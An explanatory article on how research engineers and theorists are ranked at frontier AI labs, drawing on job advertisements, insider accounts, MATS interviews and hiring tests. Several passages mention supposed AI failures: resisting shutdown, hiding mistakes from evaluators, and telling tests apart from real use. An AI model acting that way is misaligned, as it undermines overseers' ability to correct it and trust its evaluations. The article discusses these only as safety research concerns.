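# The prestige of research engineers and theorists in frontier AI labs

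## Who counts as a research engineer and who as a theorist in an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Its technical staff write software, run experiments on neural networks, study the results and decide what to try next. People often claim that staff who run large experiments and build the infrastructure for them have more prestige among their colleagues than staff who analyze or predict. This claim matters for safety because some warnings about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. Those warnings have to rest on argument, and the people who raise them may do work that their colleagues don't respect much.

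Most public knowledge of who does what in a lab comes from job advertisements and careers pages, along with a few accounts by people who worked in one. Labs write advertisements to attract applicants, so the ads are good evidence of the skills a lab wants but weak evidence of how colleagues treat one another.

### Engineers, scientists and theorists

Industrial labs have long used two research titles, research scientist and research engineer. In *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, part of an undated guide to job interviews, Chip Huyen writes that scientists traditionally come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments to test them. Scientist jobs typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences, while engineer jobs do not. Huyen adds that the two do the same work on some teams and attributes the separate titles mainly to bureaucracy, though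 scientists are supposed to have more academic clout and often earn more.

Current job advertisements still distinguish the two roles, but the roles overlap. In *Research Engineer*, OpenAI wants strong programmers with experience of large distributed systems (software that spreads one job over many machines), but it also expects them to build "the science behind the algorithms". In *Research Scientist*, it looks for a record of new ideas and the ability to own a research agenda, including the choice of problems. Google DeepMind, in *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind*, expects its engineer to turn scientists' mathematical concepts and hypotheses into dependable code. Anthropic, which gave both groups the same title, Member of Technical Staff, in *Join the team*, tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering.

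In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) drew on public job material from leading labs and large technology companies and concluded that the titles of scientist and engineer now mark positions on a spectrum. In this scheme, proposing new algorithms is primary work for scientists and something engineers do often. Engineers need a great deal of skill at making code run fast, while scientists need only basic skill. Piskala concedes that public job material can be aspirational, and did not measure what people with these titles do.

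None of these titles is "theorist", so the word here means someone whose main output is analysis, proof, prediction or conceptual argument, whatever the person's title or degree. A research scientist who spends the week training models is not a theorist by this definition, even if the resulting paper contains many equations. Discussions of prestige in AI labs easily confuse the distinction between experiment and analysis, which is about what people produce, with the one between engineer and scientist, which is about titles and degrees. A lab could stop distinguishing engineers from scientists and still separate experiment from analysis.

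### From idea to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Research staff move from an idea to small experiments, then to a large training run, evaluation and release, often returning to earlier steps.

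Ideas can start almost anywhere in a lab. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an account by a former employee who joined in May 2024 and stayed about a year, describes small groups who began work on an idea without asking permission and recruited a team once it showed promise. A theorist can help at this point by explaining why an approach ought to work, or by ruling one out before anyone spends money on it. Practitioners put limited trust in such explanations. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an account of training a model by Hugging Face, a company that builds and distributes open models. It reports that adding scientific papers to the training data, though they look like ideal material, does not reliably produce a stronger model and can make a small one worse, because their style is so narrow. The company therefore changes nothing in its training recipe until a test has shown that the change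 helps.

Engineers usually test a change with an ablation. They train a small model, or train a model briefly, with one component altered and compare it with the unaltered version. They also write the code and keep the runs fast so that the team can try more ideas. The theoretical problem is whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. One approach is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many runs that relates a model's error to its size, its data and the compute (processor time) used to train it. Another is hyperparameter transfer, in which researchers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model in a way that keeps them right for a large one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the practical uses of theory, but says that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

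Exploratory work of this kind is part of the research and development that can use more of a lab's compute budget than final training runs do. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They estimate that final runs accounted for 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The estimates cover only three companies and do not separate experiments from the other uses.

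In the large run, or pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The former OpenAI employee likens a big run to "giant distributed systems engineering", with odd failures that staff must debug as they appear. Hugging Face restarted one of its runs after a trillion tokens (fragments of text), even though the model had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Engineers hired through Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* may work on making the cluster of machines more reliable for big jobs.

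A theorist contributes to a training run mostly beforehand, by predicting how the error should fall so that engineers can compare the prediction with what they see. But engineers analyze too. Suppose training slows down because thousands of chips must keep exchanging updates. In Piskala's example, one remedy is a better exchange routine, and another is to exchange updates less often and adjust the learning algorithm to compensate. Choosing between them requires understanding both the machines and the mathematics.

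After pre-training produces a base model, staff refine it by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding good answers. OpenAI advertises this work under a joint title, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, and treats it as the last research step before deployment.

Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Engineers build and run the tests, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* puts an engineer in charge of designing the platform for them. The analytical work is deciding which dangers to test for and what a good result would prove. The latter is hard because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a model can tell the two apart, good behavior in tests is weaker evidence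 of good behavior after deployment, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem.

For release, engineers connect the model to filters, tools and a user interface, and watch for trouble once people start using it. Someone must also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes safety cases about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) in the work of the company's alignment researchers. This work requires both experiment and analysis, because researchers must support the argument with test results and explain what those results imply for the release decision.

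### Three kinds of theorist

Some theorists study the mathematics of learning. Training follows a rule that anyone can write down:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss (a measure of the model's error), ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate. Each step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Researchers can record every quantity in the process, so Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to understanding it is complexity, because millions of steps in a space of enormous dimension produce behavior that nobody can work out just by looking at the rule. They look for simplified networks whose learning they can solve exactly, for limits such as infinite width, and for simple laws that hold across many systems. Most of them work at universities and independent institutes. Frontier labs study the same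 subject, but their jobs emphasize practical work. Google DeepMind sought a senior research engineer for a team that investigates the principles behind large models' behavior. Anthropic advertised a post on the science of scaling, with a joint engineer and scientist title, that involved designing and running experiments.

Forecasters predict what future models will be able to do, and when. A lab may be able to use a scaling law to predict how far a model's error will fall, but not whether the model will be able to find a software vulnerability or carry out a week of work unaided. To predict these abilities, forecasters use trends in test scores, surveys of expert judgment, and scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios prepared with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

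Other theorists reason about how advanced systems could fail. They might argue that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal would have reason to resist being switched off, or that training a model to please its evaluators could teach it to hide mistakes from them. A warning is a theoretical safety concern if it rests mainly on such reasoning and no experiment has yet shown the behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis as sources of evidence on risks from future capabilities.

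Inside a lab, "theoretical" can also describe a risk. The former OpenAI employee sorts risks into practical ones, such as hate speech, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and help with biological weapons, and theoretical ones, such as power-seeking and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Either kind can be studied by experiment or by theory. An engineer can run experiments on power-seeking, and Anthropic's alignment advertisement is for work like this, in which staff train models to misbehave on purpose and examine how the failure arises. Someone can also argue from first principles about a practical risk such as spam.

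The three kinds of theorist also wait different lengths of time to learn whether they were right. A prediction about training error can be tested in the next run. A forecast about capabilities may take years to test, and an argument about a system more powerful than any in existence can't be tested decisively until somebody builds one. Colleagues who give credit for confirmed results would therefore favor theorists whose claims can be tested sooner, even if they had nothing against theory.

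### A person's training and a person's work

Whether someone in an AI lab counts as a theorist depends on their work, not their degree. Frontier labs employ many people with degrees in theoretical subjects, but this doesn't prove that theory is respected there, because a physicist who runs experiments on language models is doing experimental work. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic reports that about half its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier experience of machine learning. These figures don't show how many of them spend their days on analysis. An engineer without a degree who writes a careful argument about how a safety method will fail is a theorist for that piece of work.

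Many people do both engineering and theory in the same week, so the labels describe kinds of work better than they describe individuals. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, makes a related distinction between Iterators, who excel at fast experiments, and Connectors, who link theory to experiment and set new directions.

### Standing and its signs

Standing, or status, is the respect and deference that colleagues give a person or a kind of work. Pay can differ from standing, because a rival's offer may force a lab to pay a lot for someone whose judgment few colleagues seek. Formal authority can differ too, since a manager can refuse a request for chips even if nobody considers the manager a good scientist. Standing is also distinct from popularity, since people often like a colleague whose technical opinion they ignore. A title can carry standing on its own. Huyen recalls a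 candidate who turned down a large technology company for a startup because the startup would call him a research scientist and the large company would call him a research engineer.

Standing matters here because it may affect voice, the term in organizational research for raising a concern or suggestion at work with people who could act on it. Someone with low standing might stay silent, or might speak up but fail to persuade the listeners. A lab that solves the first problem could still have the second.

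Nobody outside a lab can observe standing directly. Six signs give indirect evidence, and each has other possible explanations.

| Sign | What outsiders can see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advertisements, careers pages, candidates' accounts of interviews | A lab may advertise hardest for skills that are scarce |
| Pay | Salary ranges; the value of equity mostly stays private | Competing offers |
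| Compute | Estimates for whole companies, rarely for teams | Experiments need chips, and a proof may need none |
| Credit | Author lists on published papers | Large experiments need many hands, and labs leave much work unpublished |
| Promotion | The backgrounds of people in senior posts | Skill at managing, or early arrival at a fast-growing company |
| Deference in meetings | Testimony from current and former staff | The speaker may have had the better case |

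Deference in meetings fits the definition most closely but leaves the least public evidence. The former OpenAI employee wrote that the best ideas "do tend to win" there, and that the company had historically promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out. His account is useful and first-hand, but it is one person's view of a year that ended with the launch of a coding product, and he acknowledges that he saw only a small part of a large company. It is also easier to recognize that someone has carried out an idea when the idea is a program rather than a warning.

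### Three claims

The belief that labs prize engineers over theorists contains three claims, and each could be true or false whatever the truth of the others:

1. Engineers have risen relative to scientists with PhDs.
2. Experimental work outranks analysis.
3. This ordering makes theoretical safety concerns harder to raise or easier to dismiss.

If engineers gained equal standing with PhD scientists in a lab where both groups run experiments, that would not show how the lab regards analysis. A lab could also rank experiments above analysis while its scientists with doctorates still looked down on engineers. Even where experiment clearly ranks higher, a theoretical warning might get a full hearing because a respected experimenter raises it or because the lab's rules require a named person to answer it.

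A record of ignored warnings would not establish the third claim either, because commercial pressure, weak arguments, or a reasonable policy of demanding stronger evidence before delaying a product could produce the same record. To show that standing made the difference, someone would have to show that the lab treated warnings of similar quality differently depending on the standing of the people who raised them. Labs seldom release the records of internal discussions needed for that comparison, whereas the titles, advertisements and author lists relevant to the first claim are public.

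## How did engineers gain equal standing with PhD researchers?

In older industrial AI labs, a doctorate largely determined who did research and who supported it. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described this arrangement in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that at Google Brain, the research group where many of OpenAI's founders had worked, people with PhDs were the researchers, while software engineers handled data and implementation.

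McGrew complained that this arrangement made the researchers worse at research. They felt unable to write data or implementation code themselves, and he believes nobody can understand how an idea will behave on real machines without writing the code. His counterexample is Alec Radford, who did much of the work behind OpenAI's first language models. Radford studied data very closely to see what it made possible, and he wrote his own programs to collect it. McGrew compares this to painting, where the resistance of the medium shapes the picture.

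### One title for everyone

OpenAI gave its engineers and researchers the same title, Member of Technical Staff. McGrew believes this was the idea of Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, and says OpenAI used the title before he joined. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had already used it for scientists and engineers for decades. According to McGrew, the single title created "a much more level playing field", which became useful when some of OpenAI's best researchers turned out not to have PhDs. He names Radford and Aditya Ramesh as examples, and says many such people learned their trade at the company.

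McGrew helped run the system he is praising, so his account is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted than of how their staff felt. His examples are also people who became famous for research, so they show that someone without a doctorate could become a top researcher, but not that someone who spent years keeping the cluster running got the same respect.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, kept the single title. It told applicants that the boundary between engineering and research "has dissolved with the advent of large models" and promised engineers as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. But it also said that its candidates still fell into two groups, one experienced in engineering and the other in research, and that it had adapted its interviews to this.

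Andy Jones, an Anthropic employee, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that some of the company's purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variants of a model's architecture, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. He also wrote that he had never seen his colleagues more excited about a new hire than they were about an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby. Their excitement is closer to direct evidence of esteem than any job title, but Jones was trying to recruit engineers when the company was short of them, and his colleagues may have been excited partly because the hire filled a gap.

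In July 2025, Elon Musk abolished the title of researcher at his AI company, xAI, and made everyone an engineer. NDTV quoted him as calling the distinction "a thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, warned that the change could stifle breakthroughs, according to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*.

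Meta had given the title of scientist to people who did engineers' work, whereas Musk removed the grander title. Piskala cites a new research scientist at Meta, with a PhD, who had essentially a standard software engineering interview and expected to mostly write backend software and tools. Meta's approach makes sense only if "scientist" still attracts recruits more than "engineer" does, which suggests that at least some of the old ranking survived in the job market.

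### Why scale raised the value of engineering

In *It's time to become an ML engineer* (2022), Brockman wrote that great engineers could now contribute "at the same level as great researchers". He attributed this to the amount of compute OpenAI was using. OpenAI needed people to coordinate large numbers of machines, write software that was very fast in some places and flexible in others, deliver models to customers quickly, and let a small team manage a massive system. He said engineers who knew no machine learning could be useful from their first day.

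McGrew's description of training helps to explain why this work became so valuable. He says that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the compute used to train it. If I is a measure of capability and C is compute, then roughly

I = a + b log C

where a and b are constants. Doubling the compute adds b log 2 to the model's capability, whether the lab starts with a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. A lab can double its compute by buying twice as many chips, or an engineer can get the same effect by making the existing chips do twice as much useful work. On a small cluster this saves little money, but when a training run fills a whole data center it saves the cost of a second one.

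By this formula, a mathematician who finds a learning method that needs half as much compute helps the lab as much as an engineer who doubles the compute available. But the lab still needs engineers to test whether the method works in a large model. Engineering was therefore necessary for both kinds of improvement, while theory was necessary for neither, since researchers could also find better methods by trial and error. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" encouraged the same view by arguing that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight.

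Brockman returned to the subject in a 2025 talk, which the conference organizer AI Engineer published in summary. His example was AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 result on the ImageNet image-recognition test transformed computer vision. Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code for running convolutions, the network's main operation, on graphics chips. According to Brockman, some of Krizhevsky's colleagues underestimated this work until Ilya Sutskever saw that they could use it on ImageNet. The account is second-hand, since Brockman was working at the payments company Stripe in 2012. In it, both engineering and research mattered, because Krizhevsky's code made the experiment possible and Sutskever chose the problem.

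Brockman had reasons to make engineering sound important. He was an engineer who had left university without a degree, and his essay ended by inviting engineers to email him about working at OpenAI. But he also wrote that only about half of the engineers he had seen move into the field succeeded. He thought the main requirement was "technical humility". Newcomers had to accept that much of their intuition was wrong, and hold off on pushing a solution that others resisted until they knew the field well enough to be sure.

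In his talk, Brockman explained where the resistance came from. Software engineers divide a program into parts that communicate through agreed interfaces, so nobody needs to know how the other parts work. This is risky in machine learning, because a bug may make the model slightly worse without causing a visible failure. Researchers therefore want to understand every component that could affect their results. On one early project at OpenAI, they argued with the engineers over every line of code, and work stalled. He got it moving by offering several ideas at a time and gladly letting the researchers reject most of them.

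So engineers at OpenAI still deferred to researchers despite sharing a title, at least on that project. They may have done so because the researchers knew more about how training goes wrong, in which case their deference is weak evidence about prestige. Brockman described the partnership as a founding principle that the company had to keep working at.

### Google DeepMind's two titles

Google DeepMind kept separate titles for scientists and engineers. Around 2022, before Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, people who knew the leading labs argued online about whether the separation held engineers back. A former DeepMind employee said that the company clearly restricted research engineers more than OpenAI did. This person knew some research engineers who had found it difficult or annoying to lead projects because of their title, and knew of someone without a PhD who had left Google Brain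 partly because Brain was restrictive, and who then led a team at a rival lab.

A safety researcher who worked at DeepMind at the time disagreed, and could name two research engineers who were leading research projects in safety alone. The researcher agreed that most project leaders at DeepMind had PhDs, but thought this was because people with PhDs were usually better at leading research. If so, the same pattern would appear at OpenAI and Anthropic, even though they gave researchers and engineers the same title. Another participant replied that DeepMind could let engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than its competitors did, because it had separate career ladders with different expectations.

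The two sides disagreed about what would happen if DeepMind abolished the distinction but kept the same staff. The same people would lead projects if the safety researcher was right, while some engineers would take charge of work their title had kept from them if the former employee was right. To settle this, someone would need to compare people with similar experience at labs with one title and labs with two. Radford's career at OpenAI isn't enough to settle it, because a lab with two titles might also make an exception for someone that good.

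Google's 2026 job advertisements for research engineers do not require a doctorate. For a multi-agent learning post advertised in June, Google DeepMind asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and five years of software development, and listed a PhD only as a preference. Google's *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) has similar requirements but specifies eight years of experience.

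The duties are harder to separate. Google DeepMind says the engineer in multi-agent learning will "lead the engineering direction for complex research projects". In Google's *Research Engineer, Strategic Bets, DeepMind* (2026), engineers' work ranges from prototyping to designing new architectures. But Google advertised for a senior research scientist in frontier AI to identify new areas of research and help develop long-term strategy. On paper, then, an engineer can lead a project's engineering while a scientist helps decide what the projects should be about. This is compatible with both accounts from 2022, because advertisements don't show how often engineers go beyond their formal duties.

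### The alchemy dispute

The field was also arguing about how much theory mattered, though engineers could have gained equal standing with scientists without any loss to theory. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht, a professor at Berkeley, received a test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the leading machine learning conferences. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were accumulating tricks that worked well without understanding why.

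LeCun, then at Facebook (now Meta), published a reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, in which he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, and his examples included the telescope, the steam engine and the airplane. He added that theorists prefer simple phenomena and have little reason to study a complicated one until it has practical importance.

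LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because, by his account, it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight while knowing they are somewhere else. When training a model means minimizing a convex function, which has a single valley, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill with suitable steps will approach the bottom. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so researchers had no such guarantee, even though training worked in practice.

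If LeCun's history is right, theory once had so much prestige in machine learning that it helped push out neural networks, the method the whole industry now depends on. LeCun was among those who kept working on them, so he had a stake in telling the story this way. But his account helps explain why experienced researchers might distrust a theoretical argument even when they have nothing against the person making it, since many of them remember a time when the theoretically respectable choice was wrong.

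LeCun wanted theorists to explain methods that already worked, and he was helping to organize a workshop to interest mathematicians in deep learning. But he opposed ruling out methods because they lacked a theory.

Rahimi and Recht said they had not proposed this. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) wrote for both of them that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run simple, controlled experiments that explained what was happening, as an experimental physicist would, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. They thought "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort, and that simple theorems and simple experiments should both produce explanations that other people could build on.

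The disagreement was therefore narrower than the word "alchemy" suggested. Both sides wanted experiments and more understanding. They differed on whether researchers should have to explain why a successful method works, and on whether the field should be embarrassed when nobody can.

One of Rahimi's own examples shows how hard it is to separate theory from engineering. He had described training that became unstable after a small change in how a computer rounded numbers. A colleague later found the cause. At step t, the widely used training algorithm Adam divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where β₂ is a setting that is normally 0.999. The new rounding had turned 0.999 into 1, which made the divisor zero. Recht conceded that this was a fault in the software and not in the algorithm, though he stood by two other examples of instability. Explaining what had looked like a mystery about learning required knowledge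 of the implementation, which is the kind of knowledge McGrew thought researchers at Google Brain were missing.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer scientist's blog Windows on Theory, accepted that people with a practical goal should not limit themselves to methods they understand. But it argued that when the goal is to understand a subject, it makes sense to start with the parts that are easiest to study and work outward. On this view, the value of theory depends on an organization's goal, and a company that needs a better model within months has less use for theory than a university department does.

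### Theorists and experimenters in physics

Physicists built enormous machines with large teams of engineers long before AI companies did, but theorists kept their high standing. The anthropologist Sharon Traweek studied particle physicists in the United States and Japan for her book *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988). In her account, theorists generally had more prestige than experimenters, and experimenters had more than the engineers and technicians who helped them.

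The historian Peter Galison put less emphasis on rank. In *Image and Logic* (1997) he treated theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as separate subcultures, each with its own skills and idea of a convincing argument. They cooperated by working out a limited common language for the problem at hand. An experimenter could test a theorist's prediction without sharing the theorist's wider view of nature, and experimental methods could continue through a change in theory.

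If particle physicists could depend on huge machines and still admire theorists most, scale alone cannot explain why an AI lab would rank experiment above analysis. One possible explanation is that theory has a better record in physics. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters announced its discovery in 2012. Deep learning theory has contributed scaling laws, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it has little influence on everyday practice. Another is that particle physicists work mainly for universities and public laboratories, where their job is to understand nature, while researchers at AI labs work for companies that have to release products.

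If AI theorists have low standing because of their track record, they should gain respect as their predictions improve and start to save the labs money. If commercial goals are the reason, only theorists whose predictions help build the next model would gain respect. Someone who correctly predicted how a future system might fail would not, because that prediction wouldn't lead to a product.

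## Whom do the labs hire, and what do their tests select for?

The fullest public account of what AI labs look for in researchers concerns safety teams. These teams are a small part of a lab, but they seem the most likely place for someone who reasons about future systems to find a job. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS Research interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts in AI safety, for between half an hour and two hours each. They promised the interviewees anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many worked at a frontier lab. Their published summary also does not count how many people held each view.

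### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The summary describes three types: Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. Iterators experiment quickly. An experienced one can often predict how an experiment will turn out, and knows what to run as soon as chips become free. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, link theory to experiment and use their own theoretical models to choose between research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

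Interviewees at frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. Their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Almost every job at these labs also required strong software engineering skills. A lab's codebase is so large that many competent programmers would struggle to navigate it, and colleagues will build on whatever a new employee writes.

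Few organizations wanted more Connectors, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher whose ideas had already proved important. Universities valued Connectors more than labs did. In an online discussion of the findings, yams and colleagues reported that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

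Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not quite theorists. Someone who only writes proofs or arguments would be even further than a Connector from what the labs wanted. Yams and colleagues believed there were few jobs for theoretical safety research that doesn't build on current AI methods. But their definition of their subject favored theory with a strong experimental basis, which may have affected whom they interviewed.

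Weak demand for Connectors also doesn't prove that they have low standing. Small safety organizations often form around one Connector's vision, and the founder needs people to carry it out more than a colleague with a rival vision. One reader said that asking organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Yams and colleagues thought a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more than thirty Iterators, so one Connector could be very valuable even if a second was not.

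They also observed that people in AI safety seemed to treat a complete theoretical model of the risk from advanced AI as "high-status", though such models rarely make accurate predictions. So in 2024, theory may have earned people respect in the wider field without getting them hired. The interviews don't show whether staff at frontier labs shared that respect.

One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, replied that the ideas "would have to be really good", because many people who specialize in ideas don't have good ones. An employer who can't easily tell good theorists from bad ones may avoid hiring any, even if the employer admires the good ones.

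Several interviewees at growing organizations were looking for managers and had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They therefore preferred candidates with good social skills and some knowledge of AI safety to candidates with strong opinions about strategy, who might not cooperate with the existing leadership. An organization that hires this way will have fewer internal arguments, but it may turn away the people most likely to object when its leaders are wrong. These interviewees were describing management jobs at organizations with perhaps 10 to 30 staff, so their preference may not extend to research jobs at a frontier lab.

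A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, disputed the claim that labs mainly need Iterators. The member said that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that one of its major papers would have been impossible without research engineers to solve hard engineering problems. Yams and colleagues replied that research engineering was largely Iterator work, and that one manager makes it possible to employ five to ten more Iterators. They disagreed about the balance between managers, engineers and experimenters, but neither side disputed that demand for Connectors is weak.

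### Why Iterators are easier to find

According to yams and colleagues, an employer can identify a good Iterator from a résumé and a test. If two researchers have spent equally long in academia, the one who has produced many more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better Iterator. If two candidates get the same score on CodeSignal, a platform for timed programming tests, the one who finished sooner is better.

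Nobody has a comparable test for Connectors. A few interviewees thought that general intelligence or a programming score would predict who could reason well about AI safety, but most did not. The most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with the candidate at length, usually over weeks. Connectors also take longer to train, because they develop their ideas by arguing with experienced people who have little time. They may produce nothing useful for a long while.

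Programming skill takes less time to test than analytical skill, which would affect hiring even at a lab that valued engineers and theorists equally. A lab with a thousand applicants can give all of them a timed programming test, but its senior staff can't spend weeks talking to each one. Suppose the lab interviews only the one in ten who pass the test, and programming speed is unrelated to the ability to analyze a safety problem. The test would then reject about nine in ten of the best analysts. If the two abilities tend to go together, the loss is smaller, but the lab still loses more strong analysts than strong programmers. Its managers might then meet few good analysts in interviews and conclude that hardly any exist.

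Measurement also affects who gets trained. Yams and colleagues decided that MATS should favor Iterators when choosing participants, because Iterators were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. They expected many Iterators to grow into work suited to Connectors, and they planned to give the Connectors they did accept more time and contact with experts instead of judging them by early results. Even so, their decision meant that fewer aspiring Connectors would reach the labs through MATS. A training program has good reason to prepare people for existing jobs, but this makes it harder for a field to correct a shortage of theorists, because organizations that mostly run experiments will mostly have vacancies for experimenters.

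### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic publishes more than most labs about how it chooses staff. On its current careers page, it advises applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. A good theorist could get an interviewer's attention with such a blog post.

Anthropic interviews candidates by video. Those applying for technical jobs write code live in CodeSignal or Colab, a notebook that runs programs in a web browser. They may look things up, but the company suggests knowing the basic syntax and standard libraries well enough that this doesn't use up the interview time. Interviewers also ask about experience and motivation. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

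This process is open to people with unusual histories, including the roughly half of Anthropic's technical staff who arrived with no machine learning experience. Some of them, such as physicists with doctorates, may also be among the half with PhDs. All of these people could write code while someone watched. Anthropic describes no exercise that requires candidates to find the flaw in an argument about a future system, though individual teams may add one.

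One of Anthropic's stated values is "Do the simple thing that works", which it explains as taking an empirical approach and caring about the size of its impact, not the sophistication of its methods. A theorist could meet this standard with a short argument that saved the company a month of pointless experiments, but one whose strength was difficult mathematics would have more trouble, especially if the benefit was years away. The value also makes success the main reason to use a method, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht objected to in the alchemy dispute.

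Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes one Anthropic test in unusual detail. Hume helps lead the team that makes the company's code run faster on its chips. In November 2023 the company was buying many more chips and had too few engineers to make full use of them. A request on Twitter brought in more promising candidates than the company could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

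Candidates received a program written for an imaginary chip and a simulator for that chip. The program followed paths through a tree, a branching data structure, one step at a time. Candidates had four hours to speed it up by making different parts of the chip work at the same time, and Hume scored them by how many clock cycles the final version needed. The test required no knowledge of deep learning. Hume also avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because they leave too much to chance.

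More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. The highest scorer in the first group soon found a way around a compiler bug blocking a launch. The test seems to have found good engineers whom Anthropic might have overlooked if it had relied on résumés, including several of the team's best, who came straight from undergraduate study. This doesn't prove that the test predicts performance, because Hume can't say how well the rejected candidates would have done.

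The rule against single insights is sensible for this job but would seriously weaken a test for theorists. Much theoretical work depends on a single insight, such as noticing that a proof assumes something false, and a very good theorist may need months to have one. A few hours of small, independent problems can measure programming skill much more reliably than the ability to think about a question nobody has answered. Labs might therefore select for programming even if their staff had no view about which kind of work deserved more respect.

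Labs can test knowledge of existing theory more easily than the ability to judge a new argument. Around 2022, candidates for research engineer jobs on DeepMind's safety teams answered questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning, and sometimes had to derive results. These questions had known answers, so they mainly tested whether candidates had learned the existing theory.

### Advertisements for safety researchers

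OpenAI's recent advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a team that studies the risks of future AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) long before those risks could cause harm. A theorist could do much of this work, but the team's first task is to build demonstrations that make the risks "concrete for stakeholders", and its next is to turn these into repeatable tests. OpenAI wants someone who has at least four years' experience in areas such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and is comfortable working in large codebases, and a PhD is optional.

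OpenAI hires people to think about systems that don't exist yet, but expects them to show colleagues an example of the problem. This may be because arguments alone don't persuade people there, or because the team considers a working example better evidence or easier to turn into a test that the company can run on every new model.

Other OpenAI teams put even more emphasis on execution. For its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role, OpenAI wants "strong executors with excellent judgment" who will turn real failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) into training methods and tests. It doesn't require earlier work on safety. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* will study whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers, to detect misbehavior. This role calls for "strong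 empirical ML expertise" and the ability to turn vague questions into experiments that measure something.

OpenAI's advertisement for work on frontier risks comes closer to describing a Connector. The company hopes to hire someone who has "thought deeply about technical paths to safe AGI" and can set research directions, but who will also get their "hands dirty" applying methods to its models. A general alignment post involves the theoretical-sounding task of finding laws for how alignment changes as models and computing power grow, which OpenAI wants the researcher to do by designing experiments.

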